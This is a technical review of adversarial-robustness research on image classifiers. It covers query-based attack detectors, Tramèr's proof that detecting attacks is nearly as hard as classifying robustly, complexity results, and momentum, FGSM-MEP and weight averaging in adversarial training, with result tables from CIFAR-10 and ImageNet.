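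The detector caught nearly all the queries from five black-box attacks, with average false-alarm rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. Blacklight, with its recommended settings, caught 97% of the queries on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet, but with false-alarm rates of 31% and 42%. Security-camera images made up more than a quarter of the innocent queries in this test and caused most of Blacklight's false alarms, so the gap in false-alarm rates would be smaller for a service that receives few such images.

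The evidence on adaptive attackers is less clear. Lee and colleagues ran OARS against the first stage of their detector, using 20 images from each dataset and up to 50,000 queries per attack. On ImageNet, OARS selected noise of up to about 18 brightness levels per pixel value, compared with 8 against Blacklight, and no attack succeeded. But elsewhere in the paper they say that OARS does produce adversarial images, though only with so much noise that it defeats the purpose. On either account, evasion would require visible noise, if it worked at all.

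Neither version rules out a better attack. OARS also failed on every CIFAR-10 image against Blacklight, the kind of detector it was designed to beat, so the attack may have been weak in this setup. Lee and colleagues didn't test an attack aimed at the second stage, such as one that hides the trend by mixing in queries with unrelated answers.

Stateful detection also doesn't protect against attackers who need few queries. A white-box attacker, or one who relies on transfer, computes the adversarial image privately and sends it once.

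### Detectors trained against their own attackers

Some researchers have recently trained detectors on attacks aimed at the detectors themselves. For example, *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) applies adversarial training to the detector instead of the classifier.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) applies a similar idea to a second classifier, called a verifier. The original classifier stays fixed and gives the answer. The verifier starts as a copy of it and learns to give the correct label for images that fool the original. If the classifier answers "truck" but the verifier gives "truck" a probability of only 3%, the system will probably reject the image. Each class has its own threshold, set so that the system rejects about 5% of natural images.

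The training images must make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer, make the verifier miss the true one, and produce hidden-layer values typical of natural images in the wrong class. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call these typical values activation signatures. The system uses the signatures only in training.

They tested white-box attackers who tried to fool the classifier and the verifier together. The table shows what share of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the detector. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger photographs of animals and vehicles.

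| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| AutoAttack, then PGD against both networks, 8/255 | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, Euclidean length up to 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

This improves on the four simpler detectors in the same study, which let through at least 98% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. But more than half of the attacks still succeeded, even though each had to produce one particular wrong class. An attacker who would accept any wrong class should succeed more often.

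The result for Carlini-Wagner attacks is partly due to the larger changes they were allowed. A change with a Euclidean length of 3.0, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by about 14 brightness levels, compared with the 8 allowed in the other tests. The result still shows that the protection doesn't extend far beyond the changes used in training.

The signatures in the method's name didn't help detection. Removing them lowered the share of PGD attacks that got through on CIFAR-10 from 57.2% to 51.1%, although it also made the verifier less accurate on clean images. Training against attacks mattered far more, since leaving it out raised that share from 53.8% to 99.8% in a separate comparison. The useful part of this detector is essentially an adversarially trained classifier, which fits with the 2021 proof that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying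 them.

A month earlier, *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presented a way to reuse a detector that depends on a classifier's hidden layers. Such a detector stops working when the classifier is replaced, because the new network represents images differently. The method keeps most of the old detector and trains a small component to translate the new network's hidden values. Under four attacks aimed at classifier and detector together, it gave better overall detection than a detector trained from scratch, except when very little training data was available.

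### A planted signal in CLIP

In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a detector into CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with short captions such as "a photo of a dog". They measured how attacks typically shift the values in one hidden layer, then edited that layer's weights so that the same shift would produce a strong, recognisable signal. If the signal exceeds a threshold, the system makes small changes to the image to undo the attack and classifies the result. Otherwise it classifies the image unchanged.

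This raised average accuracy across 16 datasets from 1.0% to 52.3% against ten-step PGD at 1/255, where the attacker did not know about the signal. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues also tested a white-box attacker who subtracted a penalty from the attack's loss whenever the signal was above the threshold.

| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy with the defence | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.6% | 0.0% |
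| 0.01 | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 27.2% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 34.7% | 2.6% |

In the last row, a weight of 1 put so much emphasis on the signal that the attack became worse at fooling even the undefended model.

The true robustness is probably below 27.2%, since that is only the attack's best result from three weights and ten steps. Selective or orthogonal PGD would remove the need to choose a weight. The attack also took its gradients from the edited model without the repair step, so it didn't search for images that would still fool the model after repair. Its perturbation budget was only 1/255, compared with the usual 8/255.

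## The 2021 proof that detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022), first released in 2021, proved that detecting an attack is nearly as hard as classifying the attacked image correctly. Researchers had turned to detectors because detection looked easier. The proof converts any detector that is robust at a budget of ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and makes no more errors, but the classifier may take impossibly long to answer.

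### What counts as an error

A classifier's robust risk at ε is the share of images for which some change within ε produces a wrong answer. It equals 100% minus the true robust accuracy.

In the proof, a detector is a whole system that either labels an image or rejects it. It fails on an image in either of two cases:

- It rejects or mislabels the unmodified image.
- It accepts some changed version within ε and gives it a wrong label.

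The robust risk with detection is the share of images on which the defence fails. Rejected natural images count as errors, so a detector can't achieve a low risk by rejecting everything.

Under this definition, rejecting a changed image carries no penalty, even if the change is one brightness level in one pixel. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that a system can then reject many slightly altered images that it could have classified correctly. They propose a penalty for rejection that never increases as the change gets larger.

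### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr builds the classifier from the detector as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search every image within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a dog on which the detector doesn't fail, by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the changed image, it must classify the changed image as a dog, because that image is within ε of the original.

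If the detector rejects the changed image, the search in step 2 can always find an image that the detector accepts, because the original photograph is accepted and is within ε/2 of the changed image. The search may find a different accepted image first. That image is also within ε/2 of the changed image, so it is within ε of the original, and the detector therefore labels it "dog" too.

The classifier is therefore right on every image where the detector doesn't fail, so its robust risk at ε/2 is at most the detector's at ε. Its clean accuracy is also at least as high, because it copies every label the detector gives.

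An image with a single brightness value shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a real dog has value 100, a real truck has value 110, and the attacker's budget is 8. A detector can be robust on both images if it labels everything up to 101 "dog" and everything from 109 "truck", and rejects the values from 102 to 108. No classifier can be robust on both, because 105 is within 8 of both images and can have only one label. With a budget of 4, the attacker can raise the dog's value only to 104. The detector rejects 104, but the only values it accepts within 4 of 104 are 100 and 101, which are both labelled "dog", so a classifier can use that label for 104 too.

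Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can detect about twice as many errors as they can correct. With Verma and Swami's 32-bit codewords, for example, a receiver can detect up to 15 wrong bits but correct only seven.

The search makes the classifier impractical. At 4/255, a CIFAR-10 image has up to about 10²⁹³¹ permitted variants. The gradient methods that attackers use could search much faster, but they might miss an accepted image.

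### From a classifier to a detector

The converse also holds, in that a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector. The detector runs the classifier on the input, then searches within ε/2 for any image that gets a different label. It rejects the input if it finds one.

Suppose the classifier is robust on the dog photograph at ε/2, and an attacker moves the photograph by ε. The image halfway between the original and the attacked image is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier must label it "dog". If the detector accepts the attacked image, everything within ε/2 of that image has the same label, including the halfway image. The attacked image is therefore also labelled "dog", and the attack has failed.

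Turning a robust classifier into a detector lowers clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects unmodified images near a decision boundary. A detector for 16/255 built from the 2024 record holder on CIFAR-10 would accept and correctly label at most 73.71% of unmodified images, which is that classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

### Checking a published claim

The theorem lets readers quickly judge a new detector by converting the robustness claimed for it at 8/255 into the classifier this implies at 4/255, then checking whether anyone has come close to building such a classifier.

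Published results usually list false alarms and missed attacks separately, so Tramèr adds up the possible failures:

accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false alarms − missed attacks − clean errors

Roth and colleagues' noise detector, tested against ordinary PGD at 8/255 with a network that mislabels 5% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images, gives 100 − 0.2 − 0.9 − 5 = 93.9%. If this figure held against every attack, it would imply a classifier with 93.9% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr made his comparison, the best classifier trained without extra data had about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255. Even the 2024 record holder must score below 93.68% at 4/255, since that is its accuracy without any attack.

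Under Roth and colleagues' own adaptive attack, the figure is only about 62%, while Tramèr credits the detector with at least 66%. Neither number looks suspicious next to 79%, yet a better attack later cut the detection rate to zero. Passing the check is therefore very weak evidence that a detector works, although failing it is a strong warning.

A newer claim shows why the conversion matters. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, built a detector that looks for unusually large jumps between a network's layers. With an adversarially trained classifier, they report at least 93.3% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 5% false alarms, under a PGD attack on both the classifier and the detector. But they count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and they don't count false alarms as errors. If the classifier gets 85% of clean images right, counting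 its mistakes and the false alarms lowers the figure to about 74%, which is unremarkable. With an ordinary classifier, the same kind of attack reduced the reported robust accuracy to between 20.7% and 23.4%, so adversarial training seems to provide most of the protection.

### Fourteen detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. The table shows eight of the 14, including one by Raghuram and colleagues and one by Jha and colleagues. "Length" means Euclidean length, and the other budgets limit the change to each pixel value.

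| Detector | Dataset | Budget | Claimed accuracy with detection, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | Length 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Length 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Length 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
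| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | Length 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Only the detectors by Roth and Jha and their colleagues stayed below the best classifier.

Most of the designers had tested against fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the detector. Raghuram and colleagues used an adaptive attack, but it was probably far too weak. They reported that their detector missed at most 5% of attacks of length up to 8.9 on MNIST. That length is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker allowed changes that large can usually replace a 3 with a real 8, which no detector should reject.

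Attackers had already beaten at least six of the 14 detectors by the time Tramèr published his proof. Carlini and Wagner defeated three in 2017 (those of Grosse, Feinman, and Hendrycks and Gimpel), and other teams got past feature squeezing, local intrinsic dimensionality and the noise detector. Tramèr argues that the check could have raised doubts before anyone designed those attacks.

The count of 12 out of 14 isn't an estimate for all detectors, because Tramèr partly chose papers whose results were easy to convert. Some of the gaps are probably also too wide, because at large budgets he tested classifiers on changes well beyond those researchers usually train for, and a purpose-built classifier might have done better. But adding up the failures can count the same image twice, which makes the detectors' claims look weaker than they were.

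### Would unlimited computing help?

Tramèr doubts that an impossibly slow classifier would be more robust than any we have, although a defender of these detectors could argue that it might well be. The robustness of classifiers seems to be limited by data rather than computing power. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images while doing much worse on new ones. Tramèr's construction needs no additional data, and it uses unlimited computing power only to classify images after training has finished.

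 The success of generated training images has since weakened this argument, because it means that computing can partly stand in for data. But that computing goes into training, and evidence that computing at answer time helps is much thinner. Of the nine test-time defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested in 2022, none improved on an ordinary robust classifier, according to Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*

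Certified defences fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. He warns that this comparison means less than the others, because unlimited computing clearly helps with certification by letting a program check every permitted image.

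### Faster detectors built from classifiers

The converse construction is easier to approximate. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) used PGD to search for a nearby image with a different label, and rejected the input if they found one. They also retrained the classifier on the unlabelled test images it was about to classify. The full system scored 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They cite Tramèr's 79% as a sanity check, which the system passes.

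Their results leave the value of rejection uncertain. An adversarially trained network without rejection or retraining scored 44.8%. Adding rejection alone raised this to 63.4% in their main comparison. A separate test of what they describe as the same kind of model gave only 45.8%, and they don't explain the difference.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoid the search in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. An attacker with a small budget can't push an image far past a decision boundary, so the winning class on an attacked image can lead the runner-up by only a limited amount. Their detector rejects any image whose lead is below a threshold, which depends on how quickly the network's outputs can change. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of length 0.5, one version rejected 93.6% of natural images. Adversarial training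 cut this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. The detector is fast, but it is useful only if the classifier is already fairly robust.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem ignores computing time, so it doesn't rule out a fast detector for a task that has no fast robust classifier. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) studied artificial tasks where an efficient robust classifier exists but is computationally hard to find. A robust detector for such a task would imply only a slow classifier. Nobody has shown that photographs behave like these tasks.

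In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved that for classification, defending by detection and defending by answering correctly are equivalent even when both attacker and defender have limited resources. Their definitions differ from Tramèr's, so this doesn't settle whether a fast detector could exist for small changes to images.

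The theorem also requires a proper measure of distance, in which going from one image to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The usual measure of size for an adversarial patch, a small region that the attacker can repaint freely, doesn't have this property.

### Attacking, training and checking

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) compared the computational problems that attackers and defenders face. They studied networks built from additions, multiplications by constants and ReLU.

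An attacker looks for a changed image within ε of the original that gets a different label. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether such an image exists is NP-complete. A proposed image is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

To train a robust network, a defender must find weights that give every image within ε of the original the same label. An attacker needs only one image in that range that gets a different label. Deciding whether the defender's weights exist is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even for a single photograph. Computer scientists believe that such problems remain hard even for a machine that can solve any NP problem instantly.

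Checking each input as it arrives gives the attacker, rather than the defender, the harder problem. Marro and Lombardi's method, Counter-Attack, runs an attack on every input and flags the input if the attack succeeds within ε. Suppose an attacker has changed an image of a dog by at most ε so that the classifier labels it a truck. The original image is within ε of the new one and has a different label, so a search that finds a successful attack whenever one exists will always flag the new image. Running this check is NP-hard, but fooling it with a change larger than ε is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

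Marro and Lombardi suggest that attackers keep breaking defences partly because attacking a network is easier than training a robust one. This is plausible but far from proven, because the results describe the worst possible networks. Attacking is also hard in the worst case, yet PGD fools ordinary networks almost every time. Marro and Lombardi reply that problems with the same structure as robust training tend to be harder in practice.

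Counter-Attack isn't the fast detector that Tramèr's theorem allows. It flags every natural image that has an adversarial version within ε, which for an ordinary network is nearly all of them. Its guarantee also requires an exact search, which Marro and Lombardi could run only on networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. On those networks, a set of standard attacks overestimated the distance to the decision boundary by only 2% to 5% on average, so an approximate check might work fairly well. Marro and Lombardi didn't test whether that accuracy holds for networks of practical size.

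## Momentum in adversarial training, 2018 to 2026

"Momentum-based defence" covers several techniques that add momentum, a decaying record of past quantities, to adversarial training. Researchers have used momentum in the attack that makes the training images, in the starting point for that attack, in an average of the network's weights, and in the optimiser that adjusts those weights. Adversarial training already gives a network considerable robustness, so a fair test compares the same training with and without momentum. In the comparisons that come closest to this, momentum raises accuracy under AutoAttack by roughly 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

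Some of the methods also make training three to four times faster by replacing PGD with a one-step attack. Momentum is only one of the things that keep one-step training from failing.

### Momentum in the attack

Attackers used momentum first. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added it to the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g of the gradients and moves each pixel value according to the sign of that total:

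gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The attack divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so one step with an unusually large gradient doesn't dominate the total. The decay factor μ controls how quickly the weight of old gradients shrinks. If μ is 0, the attack uses only the current gradient and reduces to the basic iterative method.

Suppose that over three steps the rescaled gradient for one pixel value is +0.5, −0.2 and +0.5. The basic method moves the value up, down and up again, so it ends one step above where it began. With μ = 1, MI-FGSM's running totals are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, which are all positive, so it moves the value up three times.

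Dong and colleagues wanted adversarial images that transfer better between models. They argued that an ordinary iterative attack fits its changes too closely to the model it is attacking, and that changing the image in a steadier direction should avoid this. The table shows how often images made on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, fooled it and three other networks.

| Attack | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception v3 with ensemble adversarial training |
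|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Iterative, without momentum | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 7.5% |
| Iterative, with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.1% |

Adding momentum to the iterative attack roughly doubled its transfer rate, and the momentum version won both attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. Momentum made no difference to the white-box success rate, because the ordinary iterative attack already succeeded every time.

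Attacks have more room for improvement against robust networks, but momentum doesn't seem to help there either. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked eleven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with both MI-FGSM and ten-step PGD at 8/255. Accuracy was 0.2 to 1.3 points higher under MI-FGSM on all eleven, so the momentum attack was slightly weaker.

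APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, uses a milder form of momentum. Each move is three quarters of an ordinary PGD step plus one quarter of the previous move. If the PGD step would change a pixel by +4 brightness levels and the previous move was also +4, the pixel changes by +4. If the previous move was −4, the pixel changes by only 3 − 1 = 2, which damps back-and-forth jumps. APGD also adjusts its step size automatically, so its success against defences such as ADP doesn't show how much the momentum contributes.

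A defender can train on images made with a momentum attack instead of PGD, and Gowal and colleagues list this among the modifications of adversarial training that others have tried. There is little reason to expect it to help much, because the momentum attack is no stronger than PGD when it has full access to the network, and even using more than ten PGD steps in training brings no significant benefit.

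### Catastrophic overfitting

Momentum has been more useful in attempts to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training. Training with FGSM takes one gradient per attack instead of ten, but it risks catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to classify FGSM images very well while its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to about zero.

Training with FGSM can fail to make a network robust because FGSM takes one large step without checking the loss at the end point. Suppose the loss depends on a single pixel value. It rises as the value increases by up to 3 brightness levels, then falls, returning to its starting value at 8 levels. FGSM follows the initial rise, moves the full 8 levels and produces a harmless image. PGD with steps of 2 levels stays near the peak. If training bends the loss into this shape around many images, the network can do very well on the FGSM images it trains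 on without becoming robust.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tracked this in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, using CIFAR-10 and training for 110 epochs (passes through the training images). Plain FGSM training collapsed at about epoch 20. Starting FGSM from a random point within the budget delayed the collapse to epoch 74. In both cases, the training attack stopped fooling the network just as robust accuracy disappeared. Training with two-step PGD didn't collapse.

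At its best point, the network trained with random starts correctly classified 73.8% of clean images and 37.1% of images under AutoAttack. By the end of training, these figures were 83.8% and 0%. Clean accuracy rose because the network was by then effectively training on harmless images. Someone who watched only clean accuracy and the training loss would think training was going well.

Gui and colleagues also found that, after the collapse, most of the clean images the network had misclassified were classified correctly once FGSM had changed them. One possible explanation is that FGSM uses the true label to compute its changes, so the changes can contain information about the label that the network may learn to use.

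They also tested whether weak training images cause the collapse. In a normal run, accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 43.3% and ended at 1.2%. When they discarded every attacked image with a loss below 1.5, which removed about half of them, accuracy peaked at 50.9% and ended at 50.8%. This supports the idea that weak images cause the collapse. But discarding only the 1% of images with the highest losses also prevented it, which doesn't fit that explanation. Whether a run collapses is partly luck, so repeating each experiment several times would make the results more convincing.

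### Starting from earlier perturbations

Two-step PGD training works like FGSM training that starts from an already adversarial image, but the extra step takes time. Jia and colleagues wanted such a starting point for free, so they reused perturbations from earlier in training. They tried three sources:

- **The previous batch.** The perturbations belong to different images, but they cost almost nothing to store.
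- **The previous epoch.** Each image starts from its own last perturbation.
- **All previous epochs.** Each image starts from a perturbation based on a decaying total of its past gradient signs. This version is called FGSM-MEP.

For each image, FGSM-MEP stores a starting perturbation η and a running total g. In each epoch it computes

s = sign( ∇ₓL(x + η) )

g ← μ · g + s

δ = Π( η + α · s )

η ← Π( η + α · sign(g) )

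The network trains on x + δ, and the new η is the starting point for the next epoch. Π clips every value to the budget. The step size α is usually the full budget of 8/255.

Even without momentum, reusing an image's last perturbation makes the attack depend partly on earlier gradients. Suppose the stored change to one pixel value is +8 levels. If the new gradient also points up, clipping keeps the change at +8. If the gradient points down, the step brings the change to 0, and it reaches −8 only if the gradient points down again in the next epoch.

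In the published equations, the momentum term doesn't add the longer memory it is meant to. Each entry of s is +1 or −1 (unless the gradient is exactly zero), and Jia and colleagues set μ to 0.3. The running total therefore never exceeds 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + … ≈ 1.43 in magnitude, so past gradients contribute at most 0.3 × 1.43 ≈ 0.43 to the next total, which is too little to outweigh the new entry. As a result, the sign of g always equals s, the new η always equals δ, and the method is the same as starting from the previous epoch's perturbation. Momentum could change the outcome only if μ were above 0.5. Any real difference between the two versions must come from chance or from something in the code that the equations leave out.

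The paper's theoretical argument has a similar problem. It assumes that an attack step changes the perturbation by a Euclidean length of at most ε, which is false if even two values change by ε. A step that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by ε has a length of about 55ε.

### What FGSM-MEP achieves

The measured results are good, whatever the reason. The table compares small ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each saved at its best point.

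| Training attack | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.3% | 52.6% | 48.7% | 265 minutes |
| FGSM, random start | 73.8% | 41.3% | 37.1% | 51 minutes |
| FGSM-MEP | 81.7% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 73 minutes |

FGSM-MEP matches PGD training in little more than a quarter of the time. Its lead shrinks from 1.6 points under the PGD attack to 0.3 under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD slightly overstates its advantage.

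The difference between the two tests matters more on larger networks. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods on a 34-layer Wide ResNet. FGSM-MEP led by 56.4% to 54.9% under 50-step PGD but trailed by 50.1% to 51.7% under AutoAttack. It took 8.3 hours to train, compared with 31.9 for the other method.

FGSM-MEP also includes a second change to training, a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs at the start and the end of the attack step:

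10 · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x + η)‖²

This makes the network's outputs smoother around each image, and a single attack step is more reliable when the loss is smooth. The 2022 paper tested each starting point with and without the penalty. These are the AutoAttack results at the best point of each run.

| Starting point | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.1% | 46.8% |
| Previous batch | 43.3% | 47.5% |
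| Previous epoch | 43.4% | 47.9% |
| Momentum over all epochs | 44.0% | 49.0% |

Compared with starting from the previous epoch, momentum added 0.6 points without the penalty and 1.1 with it. The penalty added about five points to the momentum version and nearly ten to random starts. It also kept the random-start network from collapsing, so momentum was not needed to prevent collapse. The penalty increased training time from 51 to 73 minutes, but the choice of starting point did not affect it.

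Random starts can do better than the result in the first row. In *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023) adjusted the random start and the step size, without the penalty. The best random version trained without collapsing and scored 42.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 43.3% for the momentum version. A better-chosen random start therefore provided most of the apparent benefit of using earlier perturbations.

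### When FGSM-MEP collapses

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argued that FGSM-MEP makes a collapse less likely but can't undo one. Once the gradients produce harmless images, the method keeps storing those gradients and starting new attacks from them.

When the 34-layer Wide ResNet was trained on CIFAR-100 ten times with each of several methods, FGSM-MEP collapsed in six runs and FGSM with random starts collapsed in all ten. In the main comparison, the final FGSM-MEP network scored 65.7% under FGSM, but 9.6% under 50-step PGD and 1.5% under AutoAttack, so testing it only with FGSM would have greatly overstated its robustness.

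Early stopping helped only partly. The FGSM-MEP network from the best point in training scored 18.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 27.6% for PGD training. On this harder task, FGSM-MEP cut the training time from 1,397 minutes to 407 but was about a third less robust.

Wang and colleagues' own method, FGSM-PCO, trains the network on a blend of each newly attacked image and the adversarial image from the previous epoch. The older image's share of the blend equals the network's confidence in the right answer on the new one. If the network is 95% confident, the new attack has failed, and the blend is 95% old image. FGSM-PCO didn't collapse in any of the ten runs. When Wang and colleagues switched to it after other methods had collapsed, the networks recovered.

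FGSM-PCO's advantage, however, is reliability. On CIFAR-10, it made a ResNet-18 no more robust than FGSM-MEP did. It scored higher under 50-step PGD (55.7% against 54.3%) but slightly lower under AutoAttack (48.0% against 48.2%).

Their comparison also gives some evidence that momentum helps. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of training from the previous epoch's perturbations fell to 25.2% under AutoAttack by the end, while FGSM-MEP stayed at 48.2%. In the original 2022 tests, the previous-epoch version had ended at 46.8%. The released code may do something useful that the equations don't describe, or the later run may have gone badly by chance. Repeated runs of both versions would show which explanation is right.

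### Memory and batch momentum

FGSM-MEP must store a starting perturbation and a running total for every training image. In single precision, each of the two would take about 0.6 gigabytes for the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 and about 770 gigabytes for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at the usual size of 224×224.

For this reason, the 2022 paper used previous-batch starts on ImageNet. With perturbations of up to 4/255, they gave 34.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD after 64 hours of training. Random starts gave 32.7% after 45 hours. The follow-up study by Jia and colleagues measured 35.4% for PGD training, which took 211 hours. The ImageNet comparisons don't include AutoAttack, which had reduced or reversed FGSM-MEP's lead on smaller images.

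Gui and colleagues added momentum to the previous-batch approach. After each batch, they mix the stored perturbation with the new one:

δ_stored ← η · δ_stored + (1 − η) · δ_new

Here η is the share of the old perturbation that the method keeps, and 0.75 worked best. It stores perturbations for one batch of 128 images, which takes less than 2 megabytes for CIFAR-10.

In tests by Gui and colleagues, a network trained without any of their additions peaked at 41.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD and ended at 14.6%. With batch momentum, it peaked at 53.8% and ended at 53.7%. Batch momentum can therefore prevent a collapse, but reusing the last batch's perturbation unchanged also prevents one, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from momentum. Their full method wasn't very sensitive to η, which suggests that the mixing itself contributes little.

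The full method includes three other changes, to the labels and the loss. It beat FGSM-MEP by 2.4 points under ten-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, it led the best of the older fast methods, excluding the group's own previous method, by only 0.3 points. The test of batch momentum alone used only PGD, so its gain might also shrink under AutoAttack.

### Robust overfitting and weight averaging

PGD training rarely collapses, but it suffers from robust overfitting, a slower loss of robust accuracy on new images when training goes on too long. The decline usually starts soon after the first cut in the learning rate. The training attack still works, but the network is learning to resist attacks on its specific training images.

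Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *MEAT*, trained a 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 45.6% but fell to 42.0% by the end of training. The simplest remedy for this drop is to save the network at its peak, which requires testing it regularly on images held back from training.

Weight averaging can raise the peak itself. Alongside the weights θ that training adjusts, the designer keeps an averaged copy θ′ and updates it after every step:

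θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

With τ = 0.995, each update keeps 99.5% of the old average and adds 0.5% of the current weights. If a weight keeps jumping between 0.9 and 1.1, the average settles near 1.0. Training continues from θ, and the designer uses θ′ only to classify images. The averaged network works somewhat like an ensemble of recent networks but takes no longer to run than a single network.

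Gowal and colleagues provide the clearest measurement, finding that averaging raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.41 points without extra training images and by 0.73 points with them. The baseline networks were copies saved near their peaks, so avoiding overfitting doesn't fully explain the gain. The gain is also well above the variation of about 0.25 points between training runs. Without extra images, averaging helped slightly more than switching to the TRADES loss.

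Averaging also made the exact stopping point less important, because the averaged network stayed close to its peak for about 25 epochs. The network reached about 50% accuracy under 40-step PGD early in training, so Gowal and colleagues suggested combining averaging with faster training methods.

Hu and colleagues found that averaging raises a network's best robust accuracy but doesn't relieve robust overfitting. After the peak, accuracy falls about as fast as it does without averaging. They argue that late in training many of the networks being averaged have already overfitted, and some of their weights have taken extreme values. An average reduces the effect of an extreme value but can't remove it, so they take the median of each weight over the saved networks instead. If a weight has the values 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 5.0 in five of them, the average is 1.84 and the median is 1.1.

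The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. SEAT, an earlier method, uses an exponential average, which gives recent networks more weight. IDBH varies the training images more strongly, for example by cropping or recolouring them.

| Method | Best point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 45.6% | 42.0% |
| With weight averaging | 52.8% | 49.9% |
| SEAT | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| With the median (MEAT) | 55.2% | 54.3% |
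| Weight averaging and IDBH | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| Median and IDBH | 56.1% | 55.9% |

Averaging seems to gain seven points here, five times as much as in Gowal and colleagues' tests. The main reason is probably Hu and colleagues' weak baseline. The 2023 study of FGSM-MEP measured 51.7% for PGD training of a network with the same design, six points more than they did.

Comparing the median with the average is more informative, because both start from the same training. The median gains 2.4 points over the average at the best checkpoint and 4.4 at the end. With IDBH, these gains shrink to 0.4 and 0.2, because averaging then hardly overfits. The median is therefore useful mainly when nothing else prevents robust overfitting. Hu and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but their direct evidence is limited to one layer, where the median produced a narrower spread of weights.

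### Averaging a network that has collapsed

Plain weight averaging doesn't prevent catastrophic overfitting. In the 2023 study of FGSM-MEP, adding it to FGSM training with random starts raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.1% to 45.2% at the best point in training, a much larger gain than averaging usually brings to PGD training. By the end of training, this accuracy was 0% with or without averaging.

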